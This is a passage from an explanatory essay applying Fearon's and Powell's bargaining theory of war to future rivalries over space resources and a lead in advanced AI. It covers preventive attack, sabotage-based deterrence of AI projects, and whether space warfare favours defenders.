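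In this example, war destroys a fifth of the whole future from B's point of view, but this loss does not deter B from attacking now because B would also lose that much by waiting. Once A is stronger, it demands the share that its odds of winning would justify, plus an extra amount equal to what B would lose by fighting. B's decision therefore depends only on how the odds change.

### If the rivals share the gains from later peace

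This result depends on A making all the demands and so taking all the gains from later peace. In Powell's version, the declining side makes the offers and has to concede only what the rising side would expect to get from a war. If p rises by Δ and fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake, very patient rivals fight when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, for example, they fight only when p rises by more than 25 percentage points.

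The case between these extremes is an even division of the gains, as Nash's rule would give in this simple setting. This is a further calculation from the model. Suppose both sides are very patient and a war would cost A and B the shares kA and kB of the whole future. An immediate war is then worth 1 − p1 − kB to B, as a share of that future. Later peace is worth what B would get from a later war, 1 − p2 − kB, plus half of what peace saves, (kA + kB)/2. B attacks only if

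p2 − p1 > (kA + kB)/2.

If each side would lose a fifth of the future in a war, the shift causes a war only if it raises A's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 70% would cause a war, but a rise from 40% to 55% would not. Small shifts are therefore safe if the stronger side will leave its rival a fair part of the gains from avoiding war, and larger shifts are safe too if war would be more destructive. But B has to be sure of getting its part after the shift, when its bargaining position is weakest.

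When the prize is cosmic, the expected losses from war could do very little to deter a preventive attack. If a war only caused a million-year delay, which would lose 0.02% of the prize, a shift in power of just over 0.01 percentage points would lead B to attack. If the war had a one in ten chance of destroying the whole prize, the shift would have to be more than 5 percentage points.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides save by not fighting. It applies wherever people divide benefits over time, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can use force or some other wasteful means to lock in a share. Powell finds the same pattern in models of coups, long civil wars, and politicians who deliberately make a policy hard to change because they expect to lose office. The rule also fits long wars better than private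 information does, since years of fighting do not make a rival's promises more reliable.

### A lead in advanced AI

The power shift that matters most for the cosmic future may be one rival gaining a lead in artificial intelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if the United States were about to develop, well before anyone else, AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Some writers think such a lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way in every domain of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt this is technically possible, but a rival government that feared for its country's survival might still attack to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear war.

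In the model, a decisive strategic advantage means that p2 is close to 1, so B gets nothing in the later peace if A chooses to take everything. A very patient B will then attack whenever its present chance of winning is greater than its losses from the war, measured as a share of the future. B might therefore accept quite poor odds, since a 20% chance of winning is enough if those losses equal 10% of the future.

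A government might attack a rival to stop it from developing an AI even if the AI would not be harmful in itself. The government might be delighted to share in the wealth and medicine the AI produced, and would much prefer that to a nuclear war, if it could be sure of getting its share. But if the AI gave the rival an advantage that nobody could overcome, the rival could break a promise to share without penalty.

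Patell and Guest explain why the usual ways of making promises believable work poorly here. A government can stake its reputation on a public pledge, but a country with a decisive advantage may no longer need anyone's good opinion, and its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. A government can also try to show good faith by making a sacrifice it cannot recover. This works only if a well-meaning government would give up more than an aggressive one. But the aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, because it plans to exploit its advantage afterwards, so it will give up at least as much.

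They also point out that Fearon's model gives A fixed goals, whereas governments change, and so do the people in them. A rival might trust the present leaders but still worry about how power will change them, or about who will hold it in ten years.

Uncertainty reduces the danger. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. Patell and Guest think that modest reassurance could then be enough. The version with shared gains can illustrate how much B would need. Suppose A has a 40% chance of winning a war now, and each side would lose a fifth of the future by fighting. B thinks that A's lead might bring A total control, and that otherwise nothing will change. B then attacks only if it puts the chance of total control above one in three. If each side would lose only a twentieth of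 the future, that threshold falls to just over 8%.

### Would a lead really shift power that much?

Fearon has argued, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that having the best AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The country would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could rehearse the whole operation, and the rival could make it harder with decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop bombs that the rival had smuggled into the country or hidden near its ports.

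A much larger economy would not change this. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, whereas conventional war is more like a wrestling match that the stronger side wins. He concludes that the fear of another country developing advanced AI first does not justify pre-emptive attacks. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, though he thinks this fanciful. He also accepts that even a temporary threat to a country's nuclear forces could set off a dangerous arms race.

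The argument is strongest for what a state already holds. Nuclear weapons make it dangerous to invade a country, but they may do less to protect its claim to places that nobody has reached. Tom Davidson has raised the possibility that one country could outgrow the rest of the world (see the section on races to settle space). That country could take most of the resources beyond Earth without invading anyone. Its rivals could still threaten nuclear war over their share, but the credibility of their threats would depend on how much the rivals cared about distant galaxies compared with their own cities.

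Nuclear weapons also deter preventive attacks. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay about two imaginary countries, uses this to argue that AI that does what its operators want would not greatly increase the chance of war. If the essay is right, a dominant country would hesitate to strike a challenger on the verge of success, for much the same reason that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while the Soviets were developing the bomb. A weaker country would have little chance of stopping a leader that was about to gain a permanent lead.

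In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to its starting point. He expects rival governments to believe wrongly that powerful AI will do what its operators want, and he expects running ever more powerful systems to destroy everyone. If he is right, the lead would not shift power to A. Both sides would gain from stopping, but both would have to recognize this, and two governments that shared the mistaken belief would still have Fearon's reason to fight.

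In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe matters more than what AI can do. He identifies preventive attack as the path to war most relevant to the AI race, but also gives reasons why China might not want to attack American projects. China might prefer to let the United States succeed first, then copy the results and put them to better use. It might also doubt that the American government could control a system built by a private company.

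Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that affect the risk of such an attack. Drawing on their work in *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to policymakers could itself increase the risk. He says most people would instinctively find it crazy to keep others in the dark, but he thinks that instinct does not fully answer the problem.

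Estimates of the danger differ widely. Patell and Guest place those of the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end, and those of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high end.

### Deterring rival projects with the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the motive for preventive attack could be a source of stability. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Since each state expects this, none should make the bid.

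Fearon's model helps show why the threat could be believable. A declining side often has trouble convincing others that it will fight, because fighting would harm it too. But if the alternative is permanent submission, B would rather attack, and A knows this. A therefore does best to stop short of the point at which B would attack, so p2 never rises far enough to cause a war.

This requires B to notice the bid in time and A to know what B will count as a bid. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives some reason to think China could watch American projects closely, since it has capable spies and the projects probably lack the security to keep them out. But the paper adds that many influential people in China seem to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might watch the decisive project progress without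 recognising its importance. Mueller expects outsiders to struggle to monitor progress with any precision, which means they could also attack a project that was never close to success.

Sabotage also differs from war in Fearon's model, where war settles the division for good. Destroying a data centre leaves the researchers and their knowledge, so the threatened shift in power may return within a few years, with each side now expecting the other to strike again. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI projects need very little investment, and that an attacker could keep cyberattacks and assassinations deniable, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. By the formula for shared gains, the cheaper an attack is, the smaller the shift needed to make it worthwhile.

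*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war as a way to control AI and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Peace would then not depend on every side being ready to attack. But restraint and assurance bring back the problem Patell and Guest describe, because an aggressive government would offer them too.

### Slower shifts, shared power and secure shares

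Several changes could remove B's reason to attack in the model. The figures below again come from the example with δ at 0.9 and war costs of 2 on each side. A 30-point rise in A's chance of winning in a single period causes a war. If the chance instead rises by 5 points a period for six periods, A can keep the peace by giving B 85% of the stake in the first period, 80% in the second and so on down to 60% in the sixth. B then gets only 10% in each later period, but the whole series is worth 4 to B at the start, the same as a war.

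Whether a shift is slow enough depends on how patient the rivals are. If an agent values next year at 99.9% of this year and would lose a fifth of the future in a war, the same 30-point rise would have to take about 500 years, assuming A takes all the later gains. Slowing AI development by a few years could therefore reassure governments that think in decades, but might do little to reassure agents that care equally about all of the future. It would also give both sides time to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

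A can also give up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to transfer or limit the sources of its power to avoid an attack, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains. In the example, A would have to keep its chance of winning below about 47% instead of letting it reach 70%. A would give up more than three quarters of the increase, but its future would be worth 6, compared with 2 if B attacks.

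A country with an AI lead might make the shift in power smaller by sharing the technology or holding back the capabilities that rivals fear most. Rivals can also make the shift smaller without the leader's help. Under RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would do this by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who is ahead in the race.

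Patell and Guest suggest an arrangement in which the leading country keeps many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the leading country broke its promises. Patell and Guest see serious difficulties with this. A penalty large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and one that seems large today could be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. A country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be able to take the chips back, if it acted before the host could destroy them.

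A third remedy is to give B a share that A cannot take back after the shift. If B gets the whole stake in the first period and permanently holds slightly more than a third of it afterward, B receives more than the 4 it expects from war. A keeps almost two thirds of the stake in every later period, which is worth nearly 6. B's share has to be secure in practice, because a written title to a third of the galaxies is worth nothing to B if A can later demand that B hand them over.

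Letting B settle its part of space before A becomes dominant would protect B only if territory is much easier to hold than to take. The new territory could also make B strong enough to demand more, a danger the next section examines. Where no share is physically secure, A would need a way to bind its own future conduct, such as AI systems built to refuse orders to break the deal. The section on whether advanced agents could bind themselves considers how well such methods could work.

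## Stakes that are also sources of power

A secure share of space would remove B's reason for a preventive attack, but it would also give B energy and materials for weapons, which B could use to demand more. The $100 in Fearon's first example has no such effect, because paying A $30 leaves each side's chance of winning a later fight at 50%. Territory, by contrast, can feed an army or control the approach to a capital, so a side that gives some up will face a stronger rival in a later fight. Both sides may prefer a small transfer to a war, but the side making the transfer may refuse because it expects more demands to follow.

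### The Finnish islands

Fearon's 1995 article illustrates this problem with the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad in a European war. The Finnish government refused to give them up, largely because it expected him to use the advantage to press for more. He had just imposed his programme on the Baltic states and could not credibly commit to leaving Finland alone. Both sides clearly wanted to avoid the war that followed.

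In Fearon's reading, the obstacle to a deal was what Stalin could do once he had the islands, though an observer might have concluded that they were indivisible or that the Finns valued them far above their size. Fearon says only that this obstacle may have contributed to the war. Private information also complicated the negotiations, and he suggests elsewhere that Finland fought partly for its reputation, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not show how much it mattered. Powell gives Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967 as other examples of stakes that were also sources of military power.

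### Why small transfers can keep the peace

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that two sides can usually bargain over stakes that are also sources of power without fighting. In his model, one side, A, proposes a division of territory in every period, and the other, B, accepts it or fights. Each side's chance of winning a fight depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. If the odds change smoothly with territory, and territory can be divided as finely as the sides like, they never fight, even though A cannot promise to stop making demands.

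If B concedes, it gets another period of peace with what it keeps, but it is weaker afterwards. If A can make its demand as small as it likes, some demand will leave B exactly as well off as fighting would. A prefers making that demand to starting a war, because A then gets everything the two sides save by not fighting. The economist Thomas Schelling called this salami tactics, in which one side takes a series of slices, each too thin to be worth a war.

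Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9 and a war would cost B 2. Each side starts with half the territory, and its chance of winning a war equals its share. If territory had no effect on power, A would demand 70% at once and B would accept. Because territory does affect power, B would fight over a demand that large, and A can take only another 2% of the territory in each period. A reaches 70% after ten periods and keeps taking territory until B has none left.

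B may not survive this kind of peace. The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. If a small lead in territory brings a large lead in strength, the side that starts ahead gradually absorbs the other. If the effect is weak, a side that gives way loses territory faster than it loses strength. Soon it has so little left to lose that it would rather fight than accept further demands, and the two sides settle near an even division. Fearon shows that these patterns hold under almost any bargaining rules that let each side fight instead of accepting an offer, provided that territory keeps moving in one direction.

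### When a concession makes power jump

The peaceful result fails if a small transfer abruptly changes the odds of victory. Fearon imagines two states with a river halfway between their capitals. A state that holds all of its own bank can defend itself, but once an enemy has a foothold there, conquest is quick and certain.

Suppose A becomes better at turning resources into military strength, so that it would win a war 70% of the time with the border at the river. War would destroy a tenth of the stake, and both sides are very patient. A then expects 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the stake from a war, more than the half it holds, and B expects 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Both would do better than this with a peaceful split of 65% for A and 35% for B. But B would have to give up land on its own side of the river, which would make A certain to win a war. A could then get 90% by fighting, so B would have to concede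 that much and keep only 10%, even if B made all the later offers. B therefore fights now for an expected 27%.

A strategic river leads to war only if one side also prefers fighting to the existing division, as A does here. If A had only a 50% chance of winning, it would expect 0.45 from a war and would leave the border alone. Fearon finds that when the two sides are equally good at turning resources into strength, this danger arises from moderate imbalances of power. Neither side wants to fight when power is roughly balanced, and when the imbalance is extreme, the weaker side has too little left for the stronger to gain much by attacking.

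Powell proved that this is the same mechanism as preventive war, except that the agreement itself, rather than an outside cause such as faster economic growth, makes one side stronger. His formula from the previous section applies here if the side making the concession also makes the offers. With a tenth of the stake at risk and very patient rivals, the threshold for war is a jump of about 11 percentage points in the odds of winning. Losing the river bank shifts those odds by 30 points, which exceeds the threshold. If the other side makes all the demands, even a tiny jump can lead to war, as in the preventive case.

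Rivals here can choose a different concession, which they cannot do when power shifts for outside reasons. B could keep its bank of the river and give A part of what the land produces, as long as A did not spend the payments on weapons. B could also use some of its land in ways that A values. Several concessions in Tomasik's deal between ecologists and welfarists work like this, since they concern how the winner uses the land rather than who controls it.

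### Which cosmic resources come in lumps

For any resource, Fearon's result suggests asking how much the smallest practical transfer would change the odds of a fight. Distant galaxies look safe to transfer by this standard, because each is a negligible part of the roughly 20 billion within reach, and they are so far apart that anything A builds in one would take millions of years to affect a fight in most of the others.

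Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the galaxies. By Powell's formula, if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, B could hand over more than two billion galaxies at once without shifting power enough to cause a war. If war would cause only a million-year delay, B could still hand over about four million at a time. Energy, raw matter and ordinary computing power should also be easy to transfer gradually, since rivals can divide them into very small amounts.

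The dangerous lumps are more likely to appear early, while both sides still depend on one solar system. If every launch depended on a few sites, giving up the last one could turn B's reasonable chance into a hopeless one. An arsenal meant to destroy all of an enemy's forces in one strike has a similar threshold, because it may add little power until it is large enough to leave no survivors. Control of an AI system far more capable than any other might also be a lump, as might an early foothold in space if industry there grows quickly (see the section on races to settle space).

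B cannot easily protect itself by trading such a lump for many galaxies, because the galaxies are worth something to B only if it can reach and hold them, and it may need the launch sites to do so. A safer deal would settle the lumps first, for instance by giving both sides the means to shut down a shared site. Once each side had its own secure route into space, they could divide the rest gradually.

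### When victory brings a lasting advantage

A stake that produces power also makes winning a war more valuable. The winner gets the income from the territory, can spend it on arms, and keeps the loser from doing the same. In 2000 the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas published a model of how this affects the choice between fighting and settling. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos) summarises such work, saying that arming for leverage in negotiations can prevent war in the short run. Over the longer run, peace is harder to keep if today's winner has an advantage in every later conflict, and hardest if the winner eliminates its rival.

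Suppose A and B share a pie worth 100 in each period, and each spends 15 per period on arms to protect its half. In peace, each gets 50 − 15 = 35 per period. A war would destroy 20 of the first period's pie and give each side an even chance of taking the rest, so each expects 40 − 15 = 25 in that period. Afterwards the loser is gone, and the winner has the whole pie without needing to arm. Each side therefore expects half of 100, or 50, in every later period.

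The table gives each side's expected total if both value all periods equally. The last column shows how much of every later pie a war would also have to destroy for peace to be as good as war.

| Periods | Peace | War | Lasting damage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 25 | none |
| 2 | 70 | 75 | 10% |
| 3 | 105 | 125 | 20% |
| 11 | 385 | 525 | 28% |
| 101 | 3,535 | 5,025 | 29.8% |

Over one period, peace is better for each side by 10, but over two periods, war is better for each by 5. Dividing the pie differently would not help, because two periods of armed peace leave the sides with a total of 140, while war leaves them with an expected 150. At least one side would therefore always do better by fighting. Unlike in the basic bargaining model, peace is wasteful here, because it uses up 30 in every period.

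Fighting is better than peace here only if victory lasts. If the war decided only who got today's pie, and both sides had to arm again in the next period, each would expect 25 + 35 = 60 from fighting, less than the 70 from peace. With a lasting victory, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so this transfer favours neither side in advance. The only overall gain is that nobody has to buy arms afterwards.

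The result reverses if war does enough lasting damage. If war destroys 10% of the second pie, it is worth 25 + 45 = 70, the same as peace. With a longer horizon, it takes more damage to make peace the better choice. But if war destroys more than 30% of every later pie, an even chance of what remains is worth less than 35 per period, so peace is better however far ahead the rivals look.

### The cost of deterring a rival for ever

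Powell reaches the same threshold by comparing what one war would destroy with what deterring a rival indefinitely would use up. If both sides are very patient, at least one prefers to fight when the share of the future that war would destroy is smaller than the combined share they must spend on arms. In the example, each spends 15% of the pie, for a total of 30%. The burden of arms can cause a war even if power does not shift and deterrence would work perfectly.

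The threshold is higher if a side can improve its odds by arming specifically for an attack. If each side could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55% this way, peace would require that war destroy more than about 36% of the future.

Powell gives the example of a letter that President Eisenhower sent to his secretary of state in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently thought the United States could deter an attack but worried that the permanent expense "would either drive us to war" or lead to a form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country owed it to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. The United States did not start one, and the letter is evidence only that a leader seriously weighed war against the expense of permanent deterrence.

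If rivals over the cosmic future have to stay armed permanently, the resources they use on arms could add up for billions of years. If a war would only delay settlement by a million years, very patient agents with linear goals would find fighting attractive once their combined arms took up just over 0.02% of all resources. If a war had a one in ten chance of destroying everything, arms would have to take up more than a tenth of all resources before these agents preferred to fight. How much they would need depends on how hard it is to attack across intergalactic distances, which the next section discusses.

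A winner might also save less than these figures suggest, because it would still need arms if a third power existed or if its own distant settlements might later develop different goals. The case for war is strongest when there are only two rivals and one victory would end the conflict permanently.

### If arms spending grows with patience

The 30% threshold assumes that spending on arms is fixed. *Bargaining Versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) lets each side choose how much to spend, and the side with more arms gets better terms. Patience then makes peace more expensive, because each round of bargaining takes place under the threat of a war that would decide the whole future. With a discount factor of 0.5, the rivals fight unless war would destroy at least a third of every period's benefits, and that threshold rises to about 82% with a discount factor of 0.9.

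The second figure should not be taken literally. If war would destroy 20% of the benefits and the discount factor is 0.9, the formula implies that each side spends twice the value of the whole pie on arms in every period, which neither could sustain. The model allows this because it puts no limit on spending. Still, it shows that lasting war damage may not be enough to keep the peace if patient rivals arm more heavily because the future is valuable.

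Laboratory evidence broadly supports this. In McBride and Skaperdas's *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014), players who could not make binding agreements about arms chose between settling and destructive conflict. They fought more often as the future became more important. *The Costs of Conflict* questions how widely this result applies, because war in that experiment did the same damage however heavily the players had armed. If larger arsenals make war more destructive, a longer future may instead make people more reluctant to start a war. Larger nuclear arsenals do make war more destructive, and larger arsenals of weapons able to wreck a galaxy presumably would too.

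Skaperdas sees the same motive in long civil wars and at the end of the Second World War. The Allies had a good idea of how strong Germany and Japan still were, but they kept fighting to prevent the kind of comeback Germany had made after the First World War. He offers the hope of lasting advantage as one explanation among several, and it is impossible to tell from these cases how much of the fighting was due to it rather than to hatred or distrust.

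### Why disarmament needs a promise

Both rivals in the example would do better by disarming than by fighting or keeping an armed peace. Each would get 50 per period, or 100 over two periods, compared with 75 from war and 70 from armed peace. But disarmament makes cheating very profitable, because in Skaperdas's model a side with any arms is certain to beat a side with none. If A secretly spent 1 on weapons and seized everything, it would get 79 in the first period, even if the attack destroyed 20, and 100 in the second, for a total of 179, compared with 100 for keeping its word.

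Partial disarmament is less tempting to break, since neither side is defenceless. If each cut its spending from 15 to 5, peace would be worth 90 over two periods and war 85. Any spending below 10 each would make peace worth more than war. Over eleven periods, however, the limit falls to 1 each, because even a small recurring expense adds up to more than the losses from a single war that does no lasting damage. To keep the peace, rivals with a long future would have to disarm almost completely or face the prospect of a war so destructive that neither would risk it.

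Rivals could also reduce the reward for arming. Skaperdas considers a single round of bargaining in which two sides divide a prize by a rule they both expect. If the rule gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning a war, each spends a quarter of the prize on arms, so half the prize is wasted. If they always split the prize evenly, neither has reason to arm. But the side with more weapons would be tempted to abandon the even split, so the rule depends on the same kind of trust as a disarmament treaty.

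Unarmed peace can sometimes last without enforceable promises. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* finds that, in a single-period model, whether it can hold depends on the combination of war damage, security of output and initial resources. Transferring resources beforehand can make peace more likely. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022) find that larger gains from trade can also reduce arming and help sustain peace over time. However, rivals in different galaxies might have little to trade except information.

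Where these conditions fail, the side that disarms needs some protection against a broken promise. If B could detect A's new weapons early enough to match them, A could not seize everything, and cheating would only bring back the burden of armed peace. Inspections may give enough warning between neighbours who can visit each other's factories, but a warning from an inspector in another galaxy would arrive far too late.

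## First strikes and whether space favours the defender

A late warning is most dangerous when the side that strikes first is likely to win. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel that either might lose. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone, because each would gain by shooting first.

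An attack is pre-emptive if the attacker strikes because going first gives better odds than being struck first. Unlike a preventive attack, it does not require either side to be in decline. Selfish agents who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their word because they expect the other side to retaliate if they cheat. Fearon points out that this doesn't help the gunslingers, since the victim may not survive to retaliate.

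### When no division is stable

In the basic bargaining model, A's chance of winning is p however the fight begins. Fearon replaces this with two numbers: pf, A's chance if A attacks first, and ps, its chance if B does. By the same reasoning as before, A has no reason to attack if its share x is greater than pf − cA, and B has none if x is less than ps + cB. A division enforces itself only if it lies between these two limits, and no such division exists if

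pf − ps > cA + cB.

The table shows how the stable range changes when each side would lose 0.1 of the stake by fighting.

| A's chance if it strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Stable shares for A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | none |
| 55% | 45% | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.2 to 0.8 |

In the top row, A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will concede no more than 0.4. Suppose they split the stake evenly anyway. Each could then get 0.6 by attacking first, but would get only 0.2 if the other attacked first. If both attack at once with even odds, each gets 0.4. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 0.4 instead of 0.5. In the bottom row, the odds are reversed to favour the defender, and the stable range is three times as wide as when the order of attack doesn't matter.

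If a war would only delay settlement by a million years, a first-strike advantage of just over 0.02 percentage points would be enough to leave agents with linear goals no stable division. If the war had a one in ten chance of destroying everything, the advantage would have to exceed about 11 points.

Fearon's result depends on what "offensive advantage" means. If it only means that attackers lose less than defenders, the range of divisions that neither side would attack to change narrows but never disappears. For example, if the odds are even and an attacker would lose 0.02 of the stake, that range runs from 0.48 to 0.52. Some weapons instead make wars more decisive, so total victory and total defeat are both more likely and stalemate is rarer. This can make peace safer, because agents who care most about survival will fear war more.

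### How much first-strike advantages have mattered

Fearon doubts that pre-emption often causes wars by itself. If the advantage of striking first were large enough to rule out every stable division, leaders would believe that one side would always want to attack, however they settled their disputes. He finds no leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when many held extreme views about the value of striking first. They had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. Military worries about being struck first arose late in the crisis, and leaders weighed them to the end against the political disadvantages of starting the war.

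He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. In the earlier example of the untested weapon, a disagreement of 0.09 left room for a deal because the combined costs of war were 0.2. A first-strike advantage of 0.15 would remove that room by bringing the total to 0.24, although neither the disagreement nor the advantage would rule out peace on its own.

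Some scholars describe pre-emption differently, as a situation in which neither side wants to attack but each would if it expected the other to. Schelling suggested that mutual fear of a surprise attack could build up in this way, while Powell argued that it could not between rational adversaries. Fearon thinks two such sides should be able to solve the problem by talking. His gunslingers cannot, because each would still want to shoot first after hearing the other's assurances.

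### The case for expecting first strikes in space

In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), an essay in *Nautilus* magazine, the philosopher Phil Torres argued that spreading into space could make human extinction more likely. Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* followed in 2020. Deudney wants people to give up many of their ambitions for space, as Milligan (2024) explains in a review.

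Torres expects settlers on different worlds to diverge. Natural selection and technology would change their bodies and minds, and each group would develop its own languages, religions and governments. They might eventually become unable to understand each other's intentions, or doubt that the others were conscious. That would set off a security dilemma, in which each group armed itself in case the others were hostile.

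On Earth, governments keep such suspicions from leading to violence between citizens. Torres thinks no government could do this between stars. A signal takes about 20 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80. If a government on Earth sent peacekeepers there, it would wait about a century to learn that they had arrived.

Anarchy alone does not explain why rivals would fight, so Torres also argues that deterrence would be weak. With billions of species in the galaxy, a victim might not know who had attacked it. New weapons have often appeared before any defence against them, and a species could be wiped out while only briefly vulnerable. A peaceful species might therefore attack a neighbour simply because the neighbour could become dangerous later. In Fearon's terms, Torres predicts that the chance of winning will be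 much higher for a species that strikes first (pf) than for one that strikes second (ps).

Gwern Branwen's *Colder Wars* (2009) makes the military argument in more detail by comparing space with the early Cold War. It argues that a nuclear first strike was tempting then because missiles could come from many places at once, would do enormous damage, could not be stopped effectively and would leave little time to respond. Branwen thinks space is worse in every respect. An attacker could approach from any direction, and could push an asteroid towards a planet instead of risking a fleet. If a billion tons of ice were heading for New York at half the speed of light, shattering it would not protect the city, because the fragments would still be coming.

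The threat of retaliation eventually made a nuclear first strike unattractive. A civilisation could deter attacks in the same way by hiding a fleet in deep space, with orders to take revenge if broadcasts from home stopped. But the fleet would have to know whom to attack. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb through its mix of isotopes, but an asteroid from the victim's own solar system would carry no evidence of who sent it. An attacker could even take an asteroid from one system and throw it at another, so that the victim blamed the wrong neighbour.

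However, retaliation does not have to be certain to deter. Suppose that, in the case with odds of 70% and 30%, each side has hidden forces that could inflict losses worth half the stake on an attacker. Compared with an even split, A would gain 0.1 of the stake by attacking if nobody retaliated, so it will hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20%. If A and B are the only rivals, B's fleet could identify the attacker at once, so Branwen's objection is serious only when there are many suspects.

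Branwen also admits that defenders would have some advantages. They could see ships coming from far away, shelter deep underground and use oceans to absorb heat, so telescopes linked to a huge laser would probably beat any plausible fleet. But an attacker could also mount lasers on an asteroid, and these would only have to keep it intact until it hit. Branwen isn't sure which side would win, but the prediction that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed assumes the attacker would.

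### Why fight over a galaxy full of spare stars?

The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He suspects that "interstellar warfare" is a contradiction in terms. Unless one side had vastly better technology, the defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. They could also destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Even if settlers had already claimed 99% of the galaxy, billions of stars would still have no defenders.

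Ćirković also objects to the weapons in Torres's longer paper, some of which could destroy galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take roughly the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. The stars would then need at least ten million years to disperse, which would give the victims plenty of time to prepare.

Ćirković adds that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, which is hardly an obstacle to government. Between nearby stars they take years or decades, delays comparable to those ancient empires faced. Only over much larger distances would delays have at least some of the effects Torres describes. He also asks why, if diversity itself leads to war, the same diversity would be safer on one crowded planet, where enemies can easily reach each other.

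The post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, raises a similar doubt. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate would seem to have less to fight about than neighbours on Earth. The post also distinguishes showing that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, which Torres's argument may do, from showing that such a war is likely, which would take much more.

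These replies explain why nobody would fight for plunder better than they explain why nobody would fight for safety. Fearon's gunslingers aren't trying to rob each other. A colony that destroys a dangerous neighbour gains security even if it takes nothing, and even if there are spare stars elsewhere. Agents with linear goals would also want the defended stars once they had claimed all the others. Ćirković expects future minds to lose the aggression that humans inherited from evolution, but an agent that wants only paperclips could attack without such aggression. His case therefore depends mostly on the military claim that defenders would have the advantage.

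### A war between neighbouring galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge examined that claim in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). "Defence-dominant" means that holding a territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a different civilisation, which controls all of it and can use the energy of all its stars. The two civilisations are about equally strong, have invented everything useful that physics allows, and cannot travel faster than light.

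The attacker could use lasers powered by Dyson spheres, shells of equipment that collect a star's light. Millidge estimates that a galaxy could focus about 10^35 watts on one spot in another galaxy. Pulling Earth apart takes roughly 10^32 joules, so the beam would do it in about a thousandth of a second. Millidge gives 10 microseconds, and Rob Wiblin, who retold the analysis for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2026, gives a few microseconds. Both figures are too short, but Earth would be destroyed either way. The victims would have no warning, because nothing could outrun the light.

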